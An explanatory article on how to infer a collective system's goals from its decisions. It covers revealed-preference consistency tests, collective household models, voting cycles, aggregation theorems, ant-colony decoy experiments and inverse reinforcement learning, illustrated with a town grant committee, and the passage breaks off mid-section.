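# Inferring the Goals of a Collective System from Its Decisions, and Using Them in Engineering

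## What it means to say that a collective has a goal

Goal inference for collectives means using what a collective does to work out which outcomes it pursues. A collective is a system whose parts interact to produce choices that an observer can ascribe to the whole, such as a jury, an ant colony, the metabolism of a cell, or a team of AI agents working on one task. Its members are the parts that themselves choose or respond. Philosophers, economists, biologists and engineers all make such inferences, but they do not all mean the same thing by a goal.

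Take a committee of three that hands out a town's money for local projects. Proposals arrive in pairs, the members vote, and the project with the majority gets the grant. Someone who asks for the committee's goal could be asking for any of the following:

- The stated aim. The charter tells the committee to help the town's poorest families.
- The designer's intention. The mayor who set the committee up wanted quarrels about small grants out of the council chamber.
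- The members' own aims. One member wants to reach as many households as possible at any price, another hates spending, and the third weighs the one against the other.
- The function for which the town keeps the committee. The council renews it every year because it spends the whole grant before the deadline, after which the regional government would take the remainder back.
- The goal that best predicts its choices. The winner is nearly always the project with the better balance of households reached against cost, and it makes no difference whether the households are poor.

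All of these can be true of the same committee in the same year. The following sections describe methods for finding the predictive goal and comparing it with the others, because people often want to know how they differ. For example, a taxpayer who has read the charter would want to know that poverty plays no part in the decisions.

"Goal" without a qualifier therefore means the outcomes that a system's choices tend to bring about and would still tend to bring about if circumstances changed. The committee, for example, also brings steady work to the town's only printer, who makes its posters. His income is not part of its goal, because if he closed, the committee would order posters elsewhere and go on funding the same projects.

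Biologists often take the function a system was selected for as a first guess at its goal. Natural selection has tuned the behaviour of individual ants to produce group outcomes more finely than it has tuned human behaviour, according to *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop. At the workshop, the insect biologist Anna Dornhaus stressed that selection acts on whole colonies, while some of the social scientists cared more about how well individual behaviour produces a collective outcome than about whether it had been selected for. The selected function is therefore a strong candidate for a colony's goal, but it can mislead about particular behaviour. When a pheromone trail closes into a loop, for example, ants may keep circling, in some cases until they starve.

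### Scores, rules and mistakes

An objective function is a goal written as a formula that scores outcomes. Economists call it a utility function, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, call it a reward function. For the committee, the formula is households reached minus cost in thousands of pounds. A clinic that reaches 90 households for £60,000 scores 30, while a playground that reaches 50 for £10,000 scores 40. The playground wins by two votes to one.

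Nobody on the committee proposed this formula as its standard. Suppose that the first member counts only the households reached, the second also subtracts three points for every thousand pounds of cost, and the third subtracts one. The first prefers the clinic to the playground, by 90 to 50. The second prefers the playground, by 20 to minus 90, and so does the third, by 40 to 30. If the playground is instead compared with a library van that reaches 70 households for £20,000, the third member sides with the first and the van wins. As long as the members differ only in how heavily they weigh cost, the majority always includes the member with the middle weight, so the committee acts on that weight. This results from the voting rule and doesn't require the third member to have any special influence. When members disagree about several things at once, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and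 C to A, and then no score fits all of the committee's choices.

A policy is the rule that says what a system does, or how probably, in each situation. An observer sees only samples of it: this pair of projects, that winner. Getting from the samples to a score takes a rationality model, which is an assumption about how a goal turns into choices. The strictest such model has the system always choose the best option. A looser one has it choose better options more often, and a common formula for that is

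P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (score of A − score of B)))

where k sets how strongly a difference in score governs the choice. With k at 0.1, the playground beats the clinic with a probability of 73 per cent if the goal is households minus cost, and of 2 per cent if the goal is households alone. A single vote for the playground then favours the first hypothesis by about forty to one. With k at 0.01 the committee decides almost at random, the two probabilities are 52 and 40 per cent, and the same vote hardly separates the hypotheses. Under the strict model it would have refuted the households-only goal outright. The strength of the evidence depends on an assumption about the committee's reliability, which the vote itself does not supply.

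### Beer's maxim and its critics

The best-known slogan for judging systems by their behaviour comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. He wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that the purpose of a system is what it does. He wanted to correct the habit of inferring a system's purpose from the good intentions of the people who design, run or promote it, and he saw no point in claiming as a purpose something that the system constantly fails to do. In one of his half-joking examples, a car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage could mend the old ones. For the company, this was perhaps a system for tying up little capital in parts, but for Beer, as the customer, it was a system for not supplying them.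 He granted that such examples might be absurd, but took them to support the view that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer".

The maxim is sound as a warning against relying on charters, but "what it does" includes a system's failures and side effects. Scott Alexander makes this objection in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Taken literally, the maxim implies that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that New York runs its buses in order to put four billion pounds of carbon dioxide into the air. The hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can and falls short because cancer is hard to cure. The bus system's purpose is to carry passengers, and the emissions are a side effect.

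Many readers defended the slogan, though they disagreed about its meaning. The most popular reading was that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. Alexander's reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the acronym abbreviates the slogan), accepts this as one hypothesis but objects that the slogan allows no other. His better argument is about prediction. He says that the hospital will eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, but will fire anyone who proposes lowering its cure rate from 70 per cent to 66. An observer would expect both reactions if the hospital's goal were to cure as many patients as possible, and neither if its goal were to cure two-thirds of them. He argues likewise about Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep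 Israeli agents out. An observer who assumes that it is trying to keep them out will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages, and will forecast better than one who drops the assumption because of the failures.

This is an objection to Beer's wording more than to his method, since Alexander also judges a purpose by how well it forecasts behaviour. They disagree about what counts as evidence. One reader took Beer to mean that an analyst must treat the system as a black box and ignore what anyone claims about it. Alexander replied with the example of the American ban on sales of advanced chips to China. Seen only from outside, the ban fits at least seven motives, including a wish to spare Chinese buyers an inferior product. Official statements, the identity of the lobbyists and the journals that policymakers read quickly rule out the silly ones. These sources are good evidence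 of what the people behind a decision wanted, but they don't settle whether the whole system pursues the same thing.

Two other replies come closer to a usable test. One quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows's view that purposes are "deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals", and added that some systems adapt when people push against them and continue towards the same result. Alexander agreed that this makes sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it. In the other reply, Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested asking whether a system would switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. Alexander liked the question but worried about a charity that could help the poor just as much while paying its chief executive nothing. The board, the junior staff and the donors would accept the change, but the chief executive would not, and the charity's conduct is a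 compromise among them, which leaves its purpose unclear. Such disagreement is typical of collectives, but it does not defeat the test, because the charity as a whole will either switch or not, and a goal used for prediction has to predict which.

### Goals that predict and groups that are agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his general account of belief and desire on prediction. *Intentional Systems* (1971) uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour an observer can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and makes the label relative to that observer's strategy. *True Believers* (1981) describes this strategy, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, and then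 predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Simpler strategies are enough for simpler things. An observer can predict what a pot on a stove will do from the laws of physics, and what an alarm clock will do from knowledge of its design. Dennett argues that goals are not just a matter of the observer's opinion, because an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact.

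Dennett himself points out that someone could claim the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This theory correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answers that the theory gives nobody any predictive power they lacked, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. Someone could similarly claim that the committee's goal is to decide exactly as it has decided. That goal fits every past vote but doesn't help us predict future ones. Beer's maxim, read literally, comes close to assigning this kind of goal.

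A useful goal also leaves out detail that makes no difference. Dennett imagines Martian physicists who can foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. The committee's goal can leave out who votes with whom, because a single score accounts for both the playground and the van, even though they won with different majorities.

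How precisely behaviour identifies a system's goal depends on how much the system can do. A thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other inputs and outputs, so very little about the mechanism makes it a device for controlling heat. Dennett argues that as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it, though in principle the number never falls to one. He allows that two rival interpretations may do about equally well, but thinks the possibility of radically different ones is practically negligible for human beings. That possibility is harder to dismiss for collectives, since a committee that only chooses between pairs of projects is closer to a thermostat than to a person in how much it can do.

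Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than successful prediction. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which builds on his 2011 book with Pettit, List says an agent must have three things: representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be; and a capacity to act on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that the book treats these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. The conditions do not restrict what an agent is made of, so List applies them to animals, robots and firms alike. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not meet them, and workers on strike do not form a group agent merely by acting together. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that an observer needs to ascribe agency to the group to explain what it does. List also uses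 this need to argue that group agents are real. If the best social science cannot explain firms and states without ascribing agency to them, he argues, we have a provisional justification for believing that they have it.

For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires, whereas for List it is only good evidence of agency. Suppose the committee's three members vote by post, never meet, and keep their own estimates of what each project costs. "Households minus cost" still predicts the results, so on Dennett's view the committee has that goal. List would ask what in the committee represents the clinic's price. Perhaps the members' separate estimates do so jointly, since he and Pettit hold that the members' attitudes, under the group's organisational structure, determine the group's attitudes. They add that the group's view on an issue need not be a simple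 function of the members' views on that issue, such as the majority view, and the standard illustration of this is the discursive dilemma.

Now suppose the clinic will actually cost £30,000. If only the second member learns this, the playground still wins, because she prefers it by 20 to 0 even at the lower price. If only the third member learns it, the clinic wins. An observer who attributes a belief about the price to the committee must therefore attribute whatever the third member believes, even when the other two know the true price. This helps predict what the committee will do, but it is odd to call it the committee's belief. If the three members instead met, agreed on one table of estimates and a common way of weighing them, and had a clerk sign the contracts, both accounts would count the committee as an agent, and anyone who wanted to correct its mistake about the price could do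 so in the table.

List sets a stricter standard because he wants to know when a company or an AI system can itself bear responsibility for harm. Pettit (2023) goes further and distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. An ant colony might have purposive flexibility, but it could hardly authorise a voice. Dennett's standard is more practical for finding out what a colony, a metabolism or a committee tends to bring about. List's conditions are then useful for investigating the mechanism behind a goal that already predicts the system's behaviour.

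### The steps of an inference

Inferring a collective's goal requires first deciding what counts as the system. When a commenter accused his government of raising house prices on purpose, Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten by asking which part of government he meant, since an affordable-housing bureau may well make homes slightly cheaper while everything around it pushes prices up. In San Francisco, as Alexander understands it, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others fight to stop the police from forcing people into them. Anyone who treats these groups as one system will conclude that it preserves homelessness and will understand neither group. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that a collective's unity comes mainly from internal or external causes and from shared purposes. Causes are the safer basis for setting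 the boundary when inferring goals, because defining the system by a shared purpose assumes part of the answer.

The next step is to test whether any single goal fits the choices. If majorities of the committee prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the investigator should stop looking for a single goal or look for one in a smaller part of the system. If a single goal could fit, the investigator can draw candidates from the charter, the mayor's intention, the members' aims and the council's reason for renewal.

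To tell the candidate goals apart, the investigator needs cases on which they disagree. Comparing the clinic with the playground separates "households" from "households minus cost", but it doesn't test the charter's concern for the poor. To test that, the investigator needs two projects that reach the same number of households at the same price, only one of which serves poor families.

Finally, the remaining candidate goal has to predict decisions that were not used to choose it. The most informative test is an intervention, a deliberate change to part of the system or its surroundings. If someone who takes off two and a half points per thousand pounds replaces the third member, the committee's own weight should move to two and a half. The library van, which beat the playground before, should now lose to it by 20 points to 25.

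## Testing whether a group's choices fit any single goal

Before comparing candidate goals for a group, an investigator can save work by checking whether any single goal could explain the group's choices. Economists have had an exact test for this since the 1960s. They designed it for shoppers, and it requires a record of what the buyer chose in each purchase and what else the buyer could have afforded. An observer infers from this record that the buyer prefers the chosen option to the other affordable ones, which is called a revealed preference.

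If a household buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, A ranks directly above B. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C through a chain, even if the household never had a choice between A and C. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) uses these rankings to define the consistency condition, which economists call the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). It requires that whenever A ranks above B, directly or through a chain, the household never bought B when A would have cost less.

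Suppose a household buys only tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £1, and the household buys two packets of tea and one of coffee. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys one packet of tea and two of coffee. It spends £5 each week, though the other week's basket would have cost only £4. Its choices therefore rank the tea-heavy basket above the coffee-heavy one in the first week and below it in the second, which violates GARP.

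Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only condition to check. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) presents his theorem as three equivalent statements: the purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, and a continuous, concave utility function that always increases with more goods fits them. Concave roughly means that extra goods add less and less utility. The utility function must be one on which the household could always do a little better with a slightly different basket. Without this requirement, any purchases would fit a household that didn't care what it bought. The theorem also means that purchases can never show that a goal has jumps in it, because a continuous goal would fit them equally well.

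The usual proof also shows how to do the test. For each purchase t, one looks for a number U_t that scores the basket, and a positive number λ_t for what an extra pound was worth at the time, so that for every pair of purchases s and t

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices)

For the tea and coffee household, the bracket is minus £1 both ways. The first week's inequality requires U_2 to be smaller than U_1 and the second week's requires the opposite, so no numbers satisfy both. Where suitable numbers exist, they define a utility function. The score of any basket, whether or not it was bought, is the smallest value of the right-hand side for that basket across all the purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) proves that this function has the properties Afriat claimed.

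Testing N purchases takes little computation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), it requires either solving a linear program with 2N unknowns and about N² inequalities or searching for cycles in roughly N³ steps.

A yes-or-no test fails a household for a single slip in a hundred purchases, so economists also measure how far a set of choices is from being consistent. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, economists shrink every budget by the same factor and then check what else the household could have afforded. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. For the tea and coffee household it is 0.8, because the other basket no longer costs less than the budget when the £5 is reduced to 80 per cent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes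 that when another basket costs exactly as much as the household spent, the index can equal one even though the data fail GARP.

### Two drinkers and one purse

Now suppose two people live in the house. One only ever drinks tea and the other only ever drinks coffee. In the first week the household spent £4 of its £5 on tea, and in the second week £1. These purchases are what we would expect if the tea drinker controlled four-fifths of the spending in the first week and one-fifth in the second.

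The household fails the test because of the shift in control; different tastes alone would not be enough. If the tea drinker had kept four-fifths of the money, the household would have bought four packets of tea and half a packet of coffee in the second week. That basket would have cost £8.50 in the first week, well over the household's budget, so the household would have passed. A single utility function that weights tea and coffee four to one would then predict everything it bought, although neither member has that goal.

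In economics, the unitary model treats a household as one consumer. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, report the criticism that this model fits poorly with methodological individualism, the principle that social explanations should start from individuals. The main alternative is the collective model. It gives each member a fixed goal and assumes only that the household is efficient, meaning that no other affordable arrangement would make one member better off without making another worse off. The model leaves open how the members divide control, and this division can change with prices, wages or anything else.

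The looser model is harder to refute, and with two goods it cannot be refuted. Any purchases can be explained by saying that one member wanted the first good, the other wanted the second, and their shares of the money changed. Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen showed in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (2007) that refuting the model for a two-person household requires at least three goods and three purchases.

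A household that also drinks cocoa shows how such a refutation works. In the first week, tea costs £5 a packet and coffee and cocoa cost £1 each, and the household buys five packets of tea and one of each of the others, for £27. In the second week coffee is the expensive drink and the household buys five packets of it, and in the third week the same happens with cocoa. Each week it could have bought either of the other baskets with money to spare, so for each of those baskets, at least one member must have preferred that week's basket to it. If the household has only two members, then for any two baskets, one member must prefer the first and the other the second. The two members therefore rank the three baskets in opposite orders and agree on which comes in the middle. But in the week of the middle basket, the household could have bought both of the other baskets together, for £22, and given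 each member at least as much as in their favourite week. An efficient household would have done that, so two members can't explain these purchases, but three members who each drink a different one of the drinks can.

### Tests on real households

Real shopping data are rarely this neat, and the best-known test of the two models uses estimated demand. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, used a series of Canadian household spending surveys to examine how purchases respond to a small rise in one price when the household gets enough extra money to offset it. If a household has a single goal, these responses are symmetric. A penny rise in the price of tea changes the amount of coffee it buys by exactly as much as a penny rise in the price of coffee changes the amount of tea.

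In a couple, a price change can also move the balance of control between the partners. That balance is a single number, so changing it shifts the household's purchases along one line, toward what she likes or toward what he likes. Browning and Chiappori proved that the table of responses must then equal a symmetric table plus one whose rows are multiples of each other (a matrix of rank one). Every table of responses meets this condition when there are fewer than five goods, so testing it requires at least five.

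The data rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and did not reject the looser condition for couples. The comparison with single people is the most useful part of the result, because a bad price index or a wrong demand formula would probably have broken symmetry for them too. It suggests that a single goal fails to fit couples' choices because two people are making them. It doesn't rule out other differences between couples and single people, and the method has to assume that households with the same measured characteristics have the same tastes.

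Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen avoided that last assumption in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009). They used the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, which interviews the same households year after year, so they could compare each couple only with itself. Their conditions resemble GARP, applied to two people whose shares nobody observes. It must be possible to assign every revealed comparison to at least one partner so that neither partner's list contradicts itself and the couple never misses a combination like the two baskets for £22. The data didn't reject the general model, or many of its special cases with tighter limits on how the partners share. With so few observations of each couple, the models could easily have passed by luck, so they also calculated how often their tests would have rejected random buying.

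A group's choices can also be inefficient. Christopher Udry found that households in rural Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than otherwise similar men's plots. If each extra hour of work or bag of manure adds less than the one before, moving some of it from the men's plots to the women's would have grown more food for the family to share. Such a household is neither pursuing a single goal of producing as much as it can nor following an efficient bargain. Most published tests on consumer goods favour efficiency, but few include evidence that they would have detected a household like this one.

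### Majorities that go in circles

The couple's choices were inconsistent because control moved between them. A committee's choices can be just as inconsistent even when each member always has one vote. Suppose three members rank a clinic, a playground and a library van as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clinic | Playground | Van |
| Second | Playground | Van | Clinic |
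| Third | Van | Clinic | Playground |

The clinic beats the playground, the playground beats the van, and the van beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. Each member's preferences are consistent, yet no score can rank every winner above the project it beat. If the chair puts two projects to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can choose the winner by setting the order. An observer who saw only the final winners might therefore find that they closely fit a single goal, which would be the chair's rather than the group's.

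Only some kinds of disagreement produce such cycles. The town's grant committee, for example, can't produce one if its members differ only over how much weight to give cost. If three voters each rank three options at random, a cycle appears one time in eighteen.

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that, with enough voters, majority voting can produce any list of pairwise results, even if every voter ranks the options consistently. To make A beat B without affecting any other result, he adds two voters. One ranks A first, B second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the opposite order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. Two such voters for each result on the list are enough. So consistent members don't guarantee a consistent group, and no pattern in a group's majority decisions is evidence that any member's preferences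 are inconsistent. Other voting rules fail in other ways, and the rule a country uses affects how closely it resembles a single agent.

Groups can also reach inconsistent judgements when they vote on reasons. Suppose the committee will fund the clinic only if the town needs it and can afford to run it. The first member thinks both are true. The second thinks the town needs the clinic but can't afford it, and the third thinks the town can afford it but doesn't need it. A majority holds that the town needs the clinic and a majority holds that the town can afford it, but a majority votes against funding it. List and Pettit generalised this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in 2002. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat the members alike, and settle every proposition by the same function of the votes on it. No such procedure can guarantee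 complete and consistent judgements for the group when the propositions are logically connected in this way.

Because of this dilemma, the committee's recorded reasons and its decision can suggest different goals, even though nobody has lied. The committee can remove the contradiction either by voting only on the reasons and letting the decision follow, which means funding the clinic, or by voting only on the decision, which means not funding it. The goal that an observer infers depends partly on which procedure the committee uses.

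### Vetoes, bargains and weighted sums

A group that acts only when everyone agrees never cycles back to an option it has given up, because every change it makes leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. But it may still have no single goal. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that such a group has incomplete preferences. For some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor counts them as equally good, so it keeps whichever it has.

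Suppose a group has two members, each with a veto, and a plan would give the first member three points and take one from the second. The second member vetoes it. If the plan had already been in force, the first would have vetoed its repeal. An observer who treats both refusals as revealed preferences will record a contradiction, although the group only kept the existing arrangement each time. Testing such a group fairly requires recording where it started as well as what it chose. Wentworth thought this kind of model suits many systems better than a utility function, because nobody can exploit the group by leading it through a series of trades to something all its members like less.

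Wentworth and David Lorell argued against this conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They pointed out that the members are missing out on gains. Suppose the next proposal is equally likely to be the plan above or its mirror image, which gains the second member three points and costs the first member one. Under the veto rule, both plans fail and nobody gains. If the two members agree in advance to let either plan through, each gains one point on average. A group that makes all such agreements fills the gaps in its preferences and comes to act as though it had a single utility function. The argument depends on members keeping the agreement. If the plan above comes up, the second member will want to veto it, and a group that can't hold its members to the agreement will keep its gaps.

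John Harsanyi had found in 1955 what form the single function must take. Suppose that every member has consistent preferences over gambles with known odds, and therefore a utility function whose average the member tries to maximise. Suppose that the group does too, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus perhaps a constant:

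U_group = w_1 × U_1 + w_2 × U_2 + … + w_n × U_n + constant

If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and none object to, the weights can all be positive. In the two-veto example, equal weights give both plans a score of +2, and the group accepts them.

This excludes many goals that sound reasonable. Suppose a group multiplies its two members' utilities because it dislikes inequality. It can give each of them five points, or toss a coin for who gets ten and who gets nothing. Each member expects five points either way, so both are indifferent. The group scores 25 for the equal split and zero for either result of the toss, so it strongly prefers the split, which Harsanyi's conditions forbid. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that fairness can also favor a coin toss. If the group must give a prize to one of two members with equal claims, a weighted sum gives it no reason to toss a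 coin, yet most people would think that fairer than handing the prize to one of them. Someone who finds that a group's goal is not a weighted sum should therefore check whether the group cares about fairness before calling it incoherent.

The weights are weak evidence of who has power. Doubling all of a member's utility numbers halves that member's weight and changes nothing else. More than one set of weights can also give the same group score. The town committee's score, households minus cost in thousands of pounds, is the third member's own standard. It also equals two-thirds of the first member's standard, which counts only households, plus one-third of the second's, which counts households and subtracts three points per thousand pounds.

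Harsanyi's gambles have odds that everybody accepts. When members disagree about the odds, a group that averages their beliefs and their goals separately will sometimes reject an option that every member prefers. Krafft (2017), in *A rational choice framework for collective behavior*, accordingly lists accurate shared beliefs, aligned utilities and coordinated actions as three conditions that together give rise to what he calls rational group agency. He notes that results from social choice, belief aggregation and distributed computing show how hard each is to achieve.

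### Ant colonies that are more consistent than ants

In the examples so far, the members have been consistent and the group has not. Biologists have found the reverse in ants. They test for consistency by adding a decoy, an option that no animal should want. Honeybees and hummingbirds that like two kinds of nectar equally can come to favour one of them when a third, inferior kind is added. The decoy does not change the other two options, so an animal that scored each option on its own merits would not change its preference. Likewise, in the formula for noisy choice, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the scores of A and B.

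Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, ran this test on *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an acorn ant that lives in colonies of 50 to 200 workers. When a colony's nest is destroyed, scouts look for a new one and the colony moves there together. The ants prefer dark cavities with small entrances. Nest A was dark but had a large entrance, while nest B had a small entrance but was bright. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split roughly equally between the two. The experimenters then added decoys. One resembled nest B but was even brighter inside, which made it clearly worse than B but still better than A in entrance size. Such a decoy tends to draw other animals' choices towards B, but it had no effect on the colonies' choices.

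A null result from 26 colonies is weak evidence on its own. If each colony chose once, the share choosing B could be off by almost 20 percentage points through chance alone, and a modest decoy effect would not have shown up. The follow-up, *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011), is more convincing because it tested isolated ants as well as whole colonies. The decoys were strong enough to switch the isolated ants' preference, but the colonies' preference did not switch.

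The likely explanation is how a colony searches, which *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes. A scout that finds a promising site goes home and recruits other ants, more vigorously the better she judges the site to be. The recruits inspect the site and recruit others according to their own judgement. Several sites gather ants in this way at once, and when one of them holds enough, the ants there start carrying the rest of the colony to it. The colony compares sites through this race, while most ants see only one site and so make no comparison that a decoy could distort.

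*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* notes that isolated ants also suffer from choice overload, while colonies do not. An ant on her own chooses well between one good nest and one poor one, but much less well among four of each, because she visits more nests before deciding. A colony does equally well in both cases. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that Franks and colleagues found colonies of a related species sometimes combining a nest's attributes into one score using a weighted sum, which is the same kind of rule as households minus cost.

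A colony can be consistent and still choose the worse option. Pilgrim and colleagues report that colonies beat single ants when two nests are hard to tell apart but do worse than single ants when the difference is easy to see. Recruitment amplifies the first scouts' reports, so an early mistake can lead the colony to the worse nest. Other swarms may not be consistent. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, studied a general model of groups in which each choice makes others like it more likely. The strength of feedback that gives the best chance of finding the best option depends on the number of options. A group with feedback tuned for two options will therefore change its preferences when it faces five, even if its goal stays the same. The ant experiments show that colonies can be consistent with the nests and numbers of options tested,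 but the model gives a reason to repeat the test before assuming the same elsewhere.

### How much a pass proves

A small number of choices can easily pass the test by chance. Suppose a household with no preferences has £5 to spend in each of the two original weeks, and each time picks a random point on the line of baskets that cost exactly £5. It fails only if it buys more than one and two-thirds packets of tea in the first week and more than one and two-thirds packets of coffee in the second. Each of these purchases has a one-in-three chance, so the household passes eight times out of nine. If only its income changes and prices stay the same, it can't fail as long as it spends all its money. A pass therefore means little until we know how often random choices would pass on the same budgets.

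More choices make the test stricter, but collecting them takes time, and the group may change in the meantime. ASU News reported in *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* that ant colonies that had to choose nests by light level later gave light more weight than entrance size. Someone who pooled the choices from before and after could find a contradiction even though the colony was consistent at each stage. *Revealed Rationality* recommends fixing a role or persona within each batch of choices and testing consistency within that role. For a committee, the equivalent is to test each term of office separately, which leaves fewer choices in each test.

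Even when a group passes a fair test on plenty of data, many goals can still fit its choices. Suppose a second household spends £4 a week. It buys one packet of tea and two of coffee when tea costs £2 and coffee £1, and the reverse when the prices are reversed. It passes because each week the other basket would have cost £5. Its purchases fit the goal of maximising T × C, where T and C are the numbers of packets of tea and coffee. They fit equally well the goal given by Afriat's construction, which here is to maximise the smaller of 2T + C and T + 2C. If tea then costs £3, coffee costs £1 and the household has £6 to spend, it will buy one packet of tea and three of coffee under the first goal, but six packets of coffee and no tea under the second.

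A system can also pass the test without pursuing a goal. A household with a standing order for the same basket every week satisfies GARP at any prices, because it buys only one basket and so can't rank two baskets inconsistently. A crowd choosing at random can pass too. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people who choose at random from what they can afford will still, on average, buy less of whatever becomes more expensive. Suppose each person in a large crowd has £4 and picks a random point on the budget line. On average they will spend half on tea and half on coffee, buying one packet of tea and two of coffee in the first week and the reverse in the second. These average purchases are the same as the second household's, and the goal of maximising tea times coffee also predicts the crowd's average at any new prices. But if a thief took everyone's coffee, a household with that goal would spend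 its next pound on coffee, while the crowd would still spend half of it on tea, on average.

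## Recovering an objective from observed choices

When a group's choices pass a consistency test, at least one goal fits them, and usually many others do too. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) computes these goals by looking for reward functions that would explain the observed behaviour, given a rationality model. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using IRL to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find the reward a natural system is optimising. The same calculation works for a highway department or a central bank if the observer treats it as one decision-maker and leaves its members' separate goals for later.

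### Data, model, candidates and fit

To infer a state highway agency's goals from where it chooses to build roads, an observer first needs a record of each decision, including the routes the agency turned down. If officials had quietly ruled out a route before the formal comparison, an observer who lists it as available will wrongly conclude that the agency disliked it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

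Next comes the rationality model. A common choice is the noisy one, in which the probability of choosing an option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)):

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum of exp(β × U(b)) over all available options b

Here U(a) is the score of option a. With two options, the formula is the one used earlier for the town's grant committee, with β in place of k. A higher β again means the choices follow the scores more closely. If a choice also affects what the agency can do later, U(a) has to include the later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

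Most IRL methods use this model, the strict one in which the system always chooses optimally, or a third called maximum causal entropy, which adds a bonus for varied choices. Skalse and Abate motivate the third model with a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster. The traveller might miss a connection, and so has reason to avoid a plan that works only if nothing goes wrong.

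The candidate rewards are often weighted sums of things the observer can measure, such as construction cost, homes demolished and travel time saved. The observer calculates how probable the recorded choices, taken together, would be under each set of weights, and keeps the set that makes them most probable.

The economist Daniel McFadden developed a method of this kind to study California's highway agency. According to Econlib, one of his graduate students at Berkeley asked him in 1965 for help with data on where the agency had put its freeways. His solution, finished in 1968, gave economists a general tool for studying choices between separate alternatives. McFadden published the theory in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975) and the empirical part under the same title (1976). He looked for an implicit criterion that the California Division of Highways behaved as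 if it were following. He tested what form of cost-benefit calculation the agency used, how it valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced its choice of routes.

Such a criterion can be useful to the people who oversee the agency even if nobody there ever wrote it down. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra million dollars of cost lowers a route's βU by 0.1 and each demolished home lowers it by 0.02. The agency then acts as though sparing a home were worth $200,000. This figure does not depend on β, because β multiplies both numbers and cancels when we divide one by the other. A legislator who thinks a home is worth more can dispute that specific figure.

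### Careful, careless and contrary agencies

Suppose an agency has often chosen between two kinds of route, A and B, that cost the same, and picked A 73 per cent of the time. Under the noisy model, the odds of A against B are exp(β × (U(A) − U(B))). The observed odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β times the difference in utility is about 1. We can infer this product from the record, but not β or the difference in utility separately.

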